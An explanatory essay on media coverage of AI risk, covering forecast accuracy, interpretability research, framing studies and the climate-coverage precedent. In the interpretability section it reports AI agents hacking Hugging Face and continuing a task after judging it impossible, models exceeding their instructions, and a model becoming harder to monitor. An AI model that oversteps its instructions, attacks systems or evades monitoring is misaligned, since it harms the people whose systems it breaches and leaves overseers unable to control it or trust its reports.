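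These forecasters were unusual. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10%. The people most often accused of exaggerating AI progress had underestimated how quickly AI would make money and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the results don't show whose AGI dates to believe. The XPT's accuracy check similarly found no link between short-range accuracy and views on risk. Someone can predict AI test scores well and still misjudge how much high scores matter for automating real work.

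Other forecasting records are mixed. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd found that what company leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey of AI researchers and found that they had dated six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by small margins.

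### Evidence or noise

A good forecaster should revise often when the evidence keeps changing. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) revises a forecast in steps that readers can check and disagree with. It describes what very fast progress would have looked like by August 2025, with AI completing eight-hour software tasks half the time, and compares this with the results. The length of task that AI could complete had been doubling every 135 days that year, against a historical average of about 210, so progress was faster than usual but well short of the fast case.

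The direction of the revisions also matters. A forecaster who knows that the next revision will move the date later should already have moved it. If forecasters had said every year that AGI was five years away, readers would be right to stop listening. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, and named the evidence each time.

There is also a strong case that the dates carry little information. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* posted his views, then moved towards later dates after thinking more carefully, though no new evidence had appeared. He admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in August that their original method had "huge weaknesses", including uncertainty about which test result would correspond to an Automated Coder. Three months later, METR's report implied a speed-up that even Kokotajlo's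 version of their model had given less than a 4% chance, and they couldn't say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

Some critics say that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting when AGI will arrive. One source of that idea is a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. Correcting the error removes one argument against the experts, but it does not show that their dates are accurate.

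A median that can move by years in a few months is a poor basis for a headline or a policy, but the forecast behind it may still be useful. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 would have mattered more to a government in January 2026 than whether his median was 2030 or 2034. Reporters could ask forecasters for the chance of a defined event by a fixed year and print the old answer beside the new one. For the hypothetical forecaster whose median moved three years later, the chance of superintelligence by 2030 fell from 32% to 28%.

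## The claim that AI's creators do not understand it

Journalists covering extinction odds and AGI dates often explain the uncertainty by saying that even the people who build AI don't understand it. Unlike a p(doom), this claim is about existing technology, so readers can compare it with research findings. It is partly true, but speakers have meant several different things by it.

### Pichai, Amodei and Altman

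In April 2023 Scott Pelley of the CBS programme 60 Minutes interviewed Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about the company's chatbot Bard. According to the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pichai said that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a "black box" because they can't quite tell why a chatbot gave a particular answer or got something wrong. He added, "We have some ideas, and our ability to understand this gets better over time." The Fox News headline *Google CEO admits people ‘don’t fully understand’ how artificial intelligence works* applied his remark about one aspect to AI as a whole, although the article included his comment about having "some ideas".

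Pelley also wrongly told viewers that a Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". BuzzFeed News reported that the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell had pointed to a paper in which Google researchers reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the program's training data. Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise, and that nobody had trained the program to translate. Pichai had described it accurately a year earlier, when he said that the program had been given no matching sentences in Bengali and English. Learning to translate without them is surprising, but 60 Minutes exaggerated the achievement.

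Two years later, in April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He also wrote that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, was on the verge of a breakthrough. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, but he feared that powerful AI would arrive sooner.

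In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted the alarming passage under the headline "The scariest AI reality" but left out the bet. The columnists did print Anthropic's statement that its researchers had made "significant strides". They then wrote that researchers worry that AI models, "because we don't fully understand them, could outsmart their human creators and go rogue". A week later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) asked readers if they would board a plane whose odds of crashing matched the odds people give for doom. Its step-by-step account of the disaster began with the "mystery" of how the models work.

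Sam Altman made the most recent of the three remarks on 2 September 2026, when he told Axios that AI models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) quotes those words near the top and the full sentence, which concludes that "caution, care is extremely warranted", at the end. Between the two, it quotes Altman as saying, "It has all gone quite well so far."

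Other Axios writers reused only the short version. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) used it in discussing the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Five days later, Scribner used it to explain how AI might improve itself beyond human control and kill everyone. Altman's sentence was about rapid progress and the abilities of AI models, and did not mention self-improvement or extinction.

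Altman had also written that week that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming so capable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted this in a column about companies that can't explain how their models work. But the consequences of very capable AI would be hard to foresee even if engineers could explain every calculation inside it.

### What people do and don't understand

Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* states that "nobody understands how large language models work", but in a 2023 research announcement Anthropic wrote, "We understand the math of the trained network exactly". Both statements can be true, because someone can know every step of a calculation without knowing why the steps produce a good answer.

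Engineers know how training works. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer has the network predict the next word of a text, then changes the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Google's James Manyika gave Pelley the example of "peanut butter and", which is usually followed by "jelly". Engineers choose the text, the size of the network and the rule for changing the numbers, but not the final numbers. This is why Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" a model.

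AI's creators know part of what the pieces of a trained network do. In image models, researchers found a car detector that responds to wheels underneath the car. Anthropic's researchers identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. Features are patterns of activity that stand for concepts such as "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more features, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

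Researchers can sometimes trace why a model gave a particular answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate Austin. Amodei described this trace in the essay that Axios quoted. The example is hard to reconcile with the columnists' claim that experts can't explain exactly why a model says "anything in particular". But Anthropic had found only a small number of these paths, by hand, and nobody has a comparable trace for most answers.

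Many models also write out their reasoning, which people can read without looking inside the network. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found that one had written, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This explains fairly clearly why the agent continued, if the written reasoning matches what happened inside the model. Google DeepMind develops tools to look for differences between the two.

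GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI told Axios that this was unintentional, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder. Axios described Astra as "better at avoiding monitoring" and concluded that AI was "getting sneakier". Both phrases suggest a motive that nobody had demonstrated.

Developers are poor at predicting what the next model will be able to do. Google's researchers, for example, discovered the Bengali translation ability after training. Developers may not even know everything an existing model can do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues wrote that makers and users routinely find new abilities, including harmful ones, years after a model is trained.

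People disagree about whether humans will keep control of future AI systems. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That finding provides little evidence about much more capable systems. Better knowledge of how models work would help people judge the danger, but the outcome also depends on what companies and governments do.

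### Neurons in late 2026

Researchers have learned a good deal about the pieces of a network since Amodei wrote his essay. The smallest pieces they usually study are neurons, units that combine numbers from earlier in the network and pass on a result. For years most researchers thought studying neurons one at a time was hopeless, because a single neuron often responded to things that seemed to have nothing in common. One famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

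Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped to establish that view, but in October 2026 his *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that it was largely mistaken. The neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Cammarata thinks that neurons in language models branch out during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

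Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, have one main function when he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and methods, so the gap between their figures exaggerates how much researchers have learned.

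Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis" and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He had removed the overall figure from a draft, but early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number". The figure then changed when it was reported in a headline, much as p(doom) estimates do. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* announced that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. Cammarata's 99–100% applies to the last layer of an improved image model, and his estimate for a language model was 90%.

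Two other papers offer similar evidence. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, so researchers can trace a model's steps through its neurons. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that keeping only the strongest 8% or so of the neurons in the tested parts of a model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. Cammarata is a co-author of the second paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

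*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to questions about password-cracking software and about who wrote the Gospels. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", since the software is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a researcher could still see how the model stored the fact.

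None of this means that researchers understand a whole model. Suppose an answer depends on 20 neurons and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one. If those chances are independent, they would understand all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Even then, they would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Cammarata says it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

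Real answers involve far more than 20 neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needed to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of how a model produces one word therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to interpret.

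Some researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so a reporter who compared them would be wrong to conclude that experts disagree wildly. Someone could know the job of nearly everyone at a large company and still have no idea why the company made a particular decision.

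The practical results are mixed as well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. It also found that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These experiments used openly available models. Hubinger wrote in September that auditing for alignment was "starting to get really hard" and that researchers would need new techniques to keep up.

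### From ignorance to danger

If people can't explain how a machine works, it is reasonable to distrust their guarantees about it, but their ignorance doesn't make any particular probability of disaster more likely to be right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to trust it because millions of people had taken it. A technology can also be well understood and still be dangerous, as nuclear weapons are.

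Amodei's essay gives another reason for caution about the inference. He thinks the difficulty of seeing inside models makes it harder both to rule out the risks and to find solid evidence for them. In 2025, the case that AI might learn to deceive people and seek power therefore relied on what he called "vague theoretical arguments", and he sympathized both with people who found them compelling and with people who found them laughable. The hacks of 2026 have since provided real evidence that models will knowingly exceed their instructions, though that falls short of a secret plan to take power.

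The best reply to the comparison with medicine is that a drug trial tests roughly what patients will later take, while nobody can test in advance how an AI model will behave in every new situation. People can ask it anything, and an agent with internet access may face situations no tester imagined. Unlike a drug, a model could also behave differently because it is being watched. Amodei says that trying to detect deceit by talking to a model is like trying to identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Testers might learn something from a model's answers, but they shouldn't rely on them.

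Medicine has had similar failures. In the late 1950s doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women, although nobody had properly tested whether it could harm a fetus, and thousands of children were born with severe malformations. This history supports calls for more testing and slower release of new AI models. It doesn't provide an estimate of p(doom), because a model in an unfamiliar situation may also fail harmlessly, by giving a silly answer or stopping. Anyone who expects extinction needs a further reason to think the unexpected behaviour would be both hostile and very competent.

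AI companies told Axios' columnists that people don't need to understand a technology fully to tame or trust it. Pichai similarly told Pelley that nobody fully understands the human mind either. The point is fair but limited, because people have had thousands of years to learn what other people are likely to do and have no such experience with machines that are better than people at most things.

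### Mystery and responsibility

Some critics object that the claim benefits AI companies. Mitchell wrote that spreading belief in "magic" properties "serves Google's PR goals". According to AIwire (2023), she suspected that Google really didn't understand how its model worked and had an incentive not to find out. Her example was the Bengali text in the training data, which Google's own researchers had counted. Not knowing what is in the training data is very different from not knowing what a billion parameters compute, because a company can fix the first problem by keeping and publishing records.

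The linguist Emily Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious abilities makes it harder to write suitable regulations, and that companies shouldn't be able to "displace that accountability to the so-called AI systems themselves". Bender (2026) later argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. If so, any claim about whether AI's creators understand it is vague.

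Amodei's essay partly supports her warning about regulation. He argued that governments shouldn't yet require companies to examine the insides of their models, because the methods were too immature to know what a law should require. He also cited the need for more time as a reason to restrict chip exports to China, which he had long favoured for other reasons. But he asked for laws requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, so he wasn't using the lack of understanding to avoid all scrutiny.

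The claim can also put more responsibility on a company. When Pichai said that people in the field don't fully understand their systems, Pelley asked, "And yet, you've turned it loose on society?" Columnists who call AI a mystery to its creators report much the same fact, but Pelley's question makes clear that someone chose to release the product.

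## Counts of frames in AI news

Researchers use content analysis to measure how common a frame is, because a few quotations, such as Pelley's question to Pichai, can't show this. People or software sort a large sample of articles into categories and count the articles in each.

### How the counting works

A content analysis starts with a rule for choosing articles, such as every article in five newspapers that contains "artificial intelligence". The researchers then write a codebook, a list of categories with instructions for applying them. Two or more people code some of the same articles separately, and the researchers check how much the coders agree.

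Simple agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two careless coders each mark a random 7% of articles as mentioning existential risk. They will agree on about 87% of the articles (0.93² + 0.07²), nearly always because neither of them marked the article. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

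The careless coders would score about zero. Perfect agreement scores 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.8.

To label thousands of articles, researchers now often use a language model and compare its labels with those of human coders on a smaller set. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the human coders agree with, and recall is the share of the human coders' labels that the model also assigned.

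High agreement shows only that coders apply a category in the same way. They might agree perfectly on which headlines contain the word "could" without learning how well those headlines convey uncertainty.

### Before ChatGPT

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) sampled 399 articles that mentioned AI and were published in USA Today, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and The Washington Post between January 2009 and September 2018. Three graduate students coded the articles, with an average agreement of 0.8 on a test set of 40. Business was the main topic of 35% of the articles. Journalists cited people from companies in 65% of the articles and scientists in 29%.

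Benefits appeared in 53% of the articles and risks in 48%. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5%. The coders gave discussions of threats to human existence low ratings for specificity, and gave higher ratings to discussions of job losses and misuse. Eight years later, critics also faulted Coxon for a lack of specificity.

Coverage still leaned towards benefits just before ChatGPT's release. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The most common cost, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

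The tone varied with the people cited. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. The sources may not have caused the difference, since a journalist covering a product launch will naturally talk to the people launching it.

### After ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without paywalls. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, just over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

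Ryazanov and colleagues used "frame" more narrowly than Nisbet does, to mean a semantic frame, the type of situation that a word evokes. "Warn", for example, evokes a situation with a speaker, a topic and usually someone being warned. A program labelled the semantic frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked 19 frames connected with danger, including weapons, theft and arrest.

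The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase may have occurred only because articles discussed AI more. The average number of mentions per article rose from 8.8 to 11.8, which gave the program more chances to find a danger frame. But danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which longer articles can't explain.

About four-fifths of this second increase came from two frames, one evoked by words like "warn" and the other by words like "risk" and "unsafe". The frame for catastrophes hardly changed, going from 0.13% before the release to 0.12% after it. The number of articles that mentioned AGI rose from 15 to 100, so someone who read the news at random would have come across the term far more often than before, but these articles made up about 1.9% of AI news in both periods.

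A danger word near "AI" doesn't always mean that AI is the danger, so two researchers read 200 such sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release (31% and 35%) and about two-thirds of those from after it (64% and 67.5%). Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other specific abuses. The share describing vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%.

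The language of AI news therefore became more alarming. ChatGPT may not be the only reason, because prominent scientists also began to warn the public in the first half of 2023. A comparison of two periods can't separate the two causes.

American journalists also write negatively about many other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 articles about other subjects. Twelve English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published the articles between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to have a moral about caution, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were overall. In North America, 33% of the articles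 about AI were negative, compared with 41% of the articles about other subjects. The two models' keywords for the morals often differed, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any particular word.

### How much of the coverage is about extinction

The most direct count of existential risk coverage comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported actual or possible harm from AI, summarize each harm in a sentence and assign it to a category. Societal risks, such as job losses and election fakes, appeared in 50.6% of these articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%.

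About 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the whole collection, were on existential risk. The search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the collection had little to do with AI. Ball and Shendruk call talk of extinction a distraction, but at least until October 2024, journalists in this sample reported present and near-term harms far more often. The counts can't show whether extinction stories took space from other stories, or what happened after Coxon resigned.

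Even 7.24% is probably too high. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the harm summaries by hand, with an alpha of 0.97, and compared the model's labels with their own. For existential risk, the model had a recall of 95% and a precision of 75%, so it labelled about 127 cases for every 100 the researchers found (0.95 ÷ 0.75). If that ratio held across the full dataset, the true share would be nearer 5.7%. This correction is rough because the test set had only 38 existential cases.

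It is also unclear which definition of "existential" the model applied. The instructions in the paper's appendix define existential threats as unequal access to AI, in almost the same words as the ethics category. This may be a copying error in the appendix. If the model did receive those instructions, it presumably used the category's name instead of the definition. The researchers use the category for more than extinction, including AI whose goals conflict with human interests and loss of control that leads to war.

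The highest percentages come from small groups of articles. In Australia and New Zealand, 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered existential risk, but the sample had very few articles from those outlets, and 23.1% could be three out of 13. Across all regions, the figures were 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones.

The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries over the same period but uses a different list of categories, with none specifically for existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", together with chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. This category appeared in 20% of the American articles that reported harm. Because the categories differ, the gap between the 7% and the 20% doesn't show that coverage of extinction nearly tripled.

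### What codebooks do with uncertainty

None of these codebooks has a category for expert disagreement, and some treat uncertainty in ways a careful reporter wouldn't expect. Vicsek and colleagues told their coders to record a harm whether the article described it as possible or certain, unless the article described it as unlikely. That rule is hard to apply to p(doom), because a 10% chance of extinction is unlikely in the ordinary sense, but few people would report it as reassuring.

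*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers, published between June 2022 and May 2023, on an index of "AI anxiety". The index counts words that express uncertainty as signs of anxiety. A headline also scores higher if it asks a question, describes AI as doing something, or names few people and places. After the release of ChatGPT, the average score rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national ones. The index is useful for finding sensational headlines, but it does not account for reporters who change "will" to "could" for accuracy.

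| Study | Period | Sample | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | 399 articles | Unforeseeable risk is one type of risk |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | 208 articles | Possible and certain harms count alike |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 5,846 articles | Risk words count as danger |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 2022–2023 | 1,682 headlines | Uncertainty words count as anxiety |
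| Piper and Pearman | 2022–2024 | 8,924 articles about AI | No separate category |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 2022–2024 | 16,312 articles reporting harm | No separate category |

Nisbet's list of frames includes scientific uncertainty. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) applies the list to 44 stories from Al Jazeera English, CNN and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, and finds that economic development was the usual frame at Al Jazeera and CNA. But the stories were about the use of AI in journalism, so they can't show how often reporters present extinction as a matter of scientific uncertainty.

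Suppose a newspaper printed the headline "AI could wipe out humanity, says researcher who puts risk at 10%, but others call figure a guess." The headline would count as a report of existential risk under Allaham and colleagues' 27-country codebook. It would score points for anxiety on Sanguinetti and Palomo's index, partly because of the word "could". A coder using Nisbet's list would probably choose scientific uncertainty, because the headline is about what experts know and dispute.

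If an editor cut "but others call figure a guess", the first two results would stay the same, but the coder using Nisbet's list might switch to the Pandora's box frame. If the editor changed 10% to 90%, all three results would probably stay the same.

Other researchers read articles closely, which lets them notice caveats that a word count would miss but not measure how common those caveats are. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes a study of The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found that reporting often reflected uncertainty about AI's future, and that "open-ended technological inevitability" was a recurring theme. Horvathova's master's thesis at the London School of Economics examined how British news portrays AI as an existential risk.

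### How to count p(doom) figures

None of these studies counts how often p(doom) figures appear in the news, checks whether caveats appear with them, or compares the coverage with expert opinion. The comparison of ten reports from September 2026 does some of this, but only for one week.

A random sample of AI news would be an inefficient way to fill the gap. If 2.8% of articles mention existential risk, a sample the size of Chuan and colleagues' would contain about 11 such articles, and only some of those would give a number. Researchers would do better to search for articles that mention AI together with words such as "extinction", "wipe out" or "p(doom)". They could draw the same number from every month since January 2023, so that September 2026 didn't dominate the sample, then weight the months by how much news each produced. They should include broadcast transcripts and paywalled newspapers,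 which Ryazanov and colleagues left out.

The coders should count each printed probability separately, because one article may contain several. About 385 randomly chosen probabilities would be enough to estimate any percentage to within five points (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²), though clusters from the same article or wire story would raise that number. For each probability, the coders would record:

- whose estimate it is, and whether the article presents it as a personal judgement
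- the outcome, deadline and conditions, and whether they match what the person originally said
- whether any caveat is in the headline, beside the number, further down or missing
- whether the article explains how the person arrived at the number
- whether anyone disputes it, and whether they dispute the size of the risk or the speaker's motives

Checking the original statements would take the most work, but it is the only way to tell whether the reporter left out a deadline or the speaker never gave one.

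To judge whether coverage is balanced, researchers would need to compare the estimates in the news with a survey that asked about the same outcome and deadline. In the 2022 ESPAI survey, 9% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 50% or more. If 30% of comparable estimates in the news were that high, such estimates would be more than three times as common in the news as among those researchers. The same coverage would look even more tilted towards high estimates if compared with superforecasters' answers.

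## Climate coverage as a precedent

Researchers have compared news coverage of climate change with scientific opinion for more than twenty years. Many newspapers once reported that scientists disagreed about the causes of global warming, although most agreed, and later largely stopped doing so. Critics of AI coverage often want reporters to learn the same lesson, but they differ about which side resembles the climate sceptics.

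### Balance as bias

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched for news stories from 1988 to 2002 containing the words "global warming" in four leading American newspapers: the Los Angeles Times, The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post. They found 3,543 stories, not counting opinion pieces and letters, and sampled roughly every sixth one, for a total of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

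| How the story treated human causes | Stories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the case that people contribute | 20 | 6% |
| Gave both sides but stressed that people contribute | 120 | 35% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 179 | 53% |
| Gave both sides but stressed the doubts | 21 | 6% |

One balanced story in the Los Angeles Times in 1992 reported that some scientists believed carbon dioxide was dangerously overheating the planet, but that sceptics saw no evidence of anything beyond natural variation. It accurately described what each side thought, but a reader would still have wrongly concluded that scientists were evenly split.

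In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human causes of warming, but balanced coverage became the norm in 1990. The Boykoffs attribute the change to politics. A small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had become prominent, and government officials had replaced scientists as the sources reporters cited most. Balance also saves work, because a reporter who lacks the time or training to check a scientific claim can instead quote somebody who denies it.

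The Boykoffs also looked at 367 stories about what to do about climate change and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They considered this biased too, because scientists had called for immediate action. Inkstain's blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that the study confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The objection is a good one, because physics can establish that burning coal warms the planet, but whether a government should force companies to burn less also depends on the costs and who pays them. The 53% is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78%.

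### How newspapers moved away from balance

*Flogging a dead norm* (Boykoff, 2007) extended the analysis to 2003–2006. American newspapers still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in the first two years but less so in the next two, while British newspapers showed no major divergence. British papers also covered the subject three times as often, according to *Clumsy Media Bias Dwindling, But U.S. Still Behind the U.K* (2007), a post on DeSmog, a campaign site that had long attacked "phony" balance.

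McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) published a much larger follow-up, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*. They coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They kept to English-speaking countries because earlier research for the Reuters Institute, based on more than 3,000 articles from six countries, had found that climate scepticism appeared mainly in the English-speaking press. Of the 2,662 articles that took a view on the causes of climate change, 90% presented people as the main driver. Another 5.6% gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 4.2% denied or played down the human contribution.

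The drop from 53% to 5.6% probably exaggerates the improvement, because the two studies counted different things. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, and they counted an article as accurate if it took human causes for granted, such as a New York Times report on a senator's plans for climate legislation. The Boykoffs looked for coverage of a debate, so they were more likely to find one. But Boykoff's 2007 study had already found a decline in the US, so the improvement can't all be due to the change in method.

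Accuracy also varied widely between newspapers. In Canada, 97% of the Toronto Star's articles were accurate, compared with 71% of the National Post's. The worst year was 2010, when accuracy fell to 82% from 91% the year before. In late 2009, hackers had published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and sceptics had presented them as proof of fraud. The episode gave reporters a reason to quote people who doubted that humans were causing climate change, although the evidence for this had not weakened.

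People still cite the 53% figure from the 2004 study, though the coverage it described has since changed. McAllister and colleagues counted 808 citations of the study since 2016 and found that people often used it as evidence of a continuing problem. Reporters have used old survey percentages about AI in a similar way. In September 2026, for example, they quoted answers from 2022.

### Why reporters changed

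McAllister and colleagues didn't test what caused the improvement. The most obvious possible cause is that the science became firmer. The United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It reviews published research every few years, and its conclusions about human influence on the climate grew steadily stronger.

| IPCC report | Conclusion about human influence |
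|---|---|
| 1990 | Emissions will certainly add to warming, but clear detection is probably a decade or more away |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | "Very likely" |
| 2013 | People are "extremely likely" to be the main cause of warming since 1950 |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet |

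A reporter in 1990 could accurately have written that scientists weren't yet sure they could detect human influence in the temperature record, but not that they doubted whether greenhouse gases would warm the planet. The Boykoffs treated the consensus as clear and consistent throughout the period they studied, so they may have judged some of the earliest balanced stories too harshly, though not those from 2001 and 2002.

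Other researchers measured the scientific consensus. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that rejected the consensus position. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified nearly 12,000 abstracts. About a third stated a position on the cause of warming, and 97% of those attributed it to people. McAllister and colleagues cite these and two other studies for the claim that 97% of relevant experts agree. Oreskes and Cook had counted papers rather than people, but reporters could now cite a figure to counter the impression that scientists were evenly split.

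Reporters also learned that some of the doubt was organised. In 1998 a draft plan leaked from opponents of climate action who had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. As the Boykoffs describe it, the plan was to recruit "a cadre of scientists who share the industry's views" and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. One proposed measure of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which made false balance a goal of the plan. The plan can't explain why balance became common, since that had happened eight years earlier, but it gave editors a reason to ask who was paying a sceptic.

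In September 2018 the BBC sent its journalists guidance admitting that it got climate coverage wrong "too often". The guidance said impartiality didn't require them to include outright deniers, just as a sports report doesn't need someone to deny that Manchester United won 2–0. The BBC was late to this change, since British newspapers had shown no major divergence from the consensus as early as 2003–2006. A less quoted part of the guidance said sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast and how severe future change would be, and about what governments should do.

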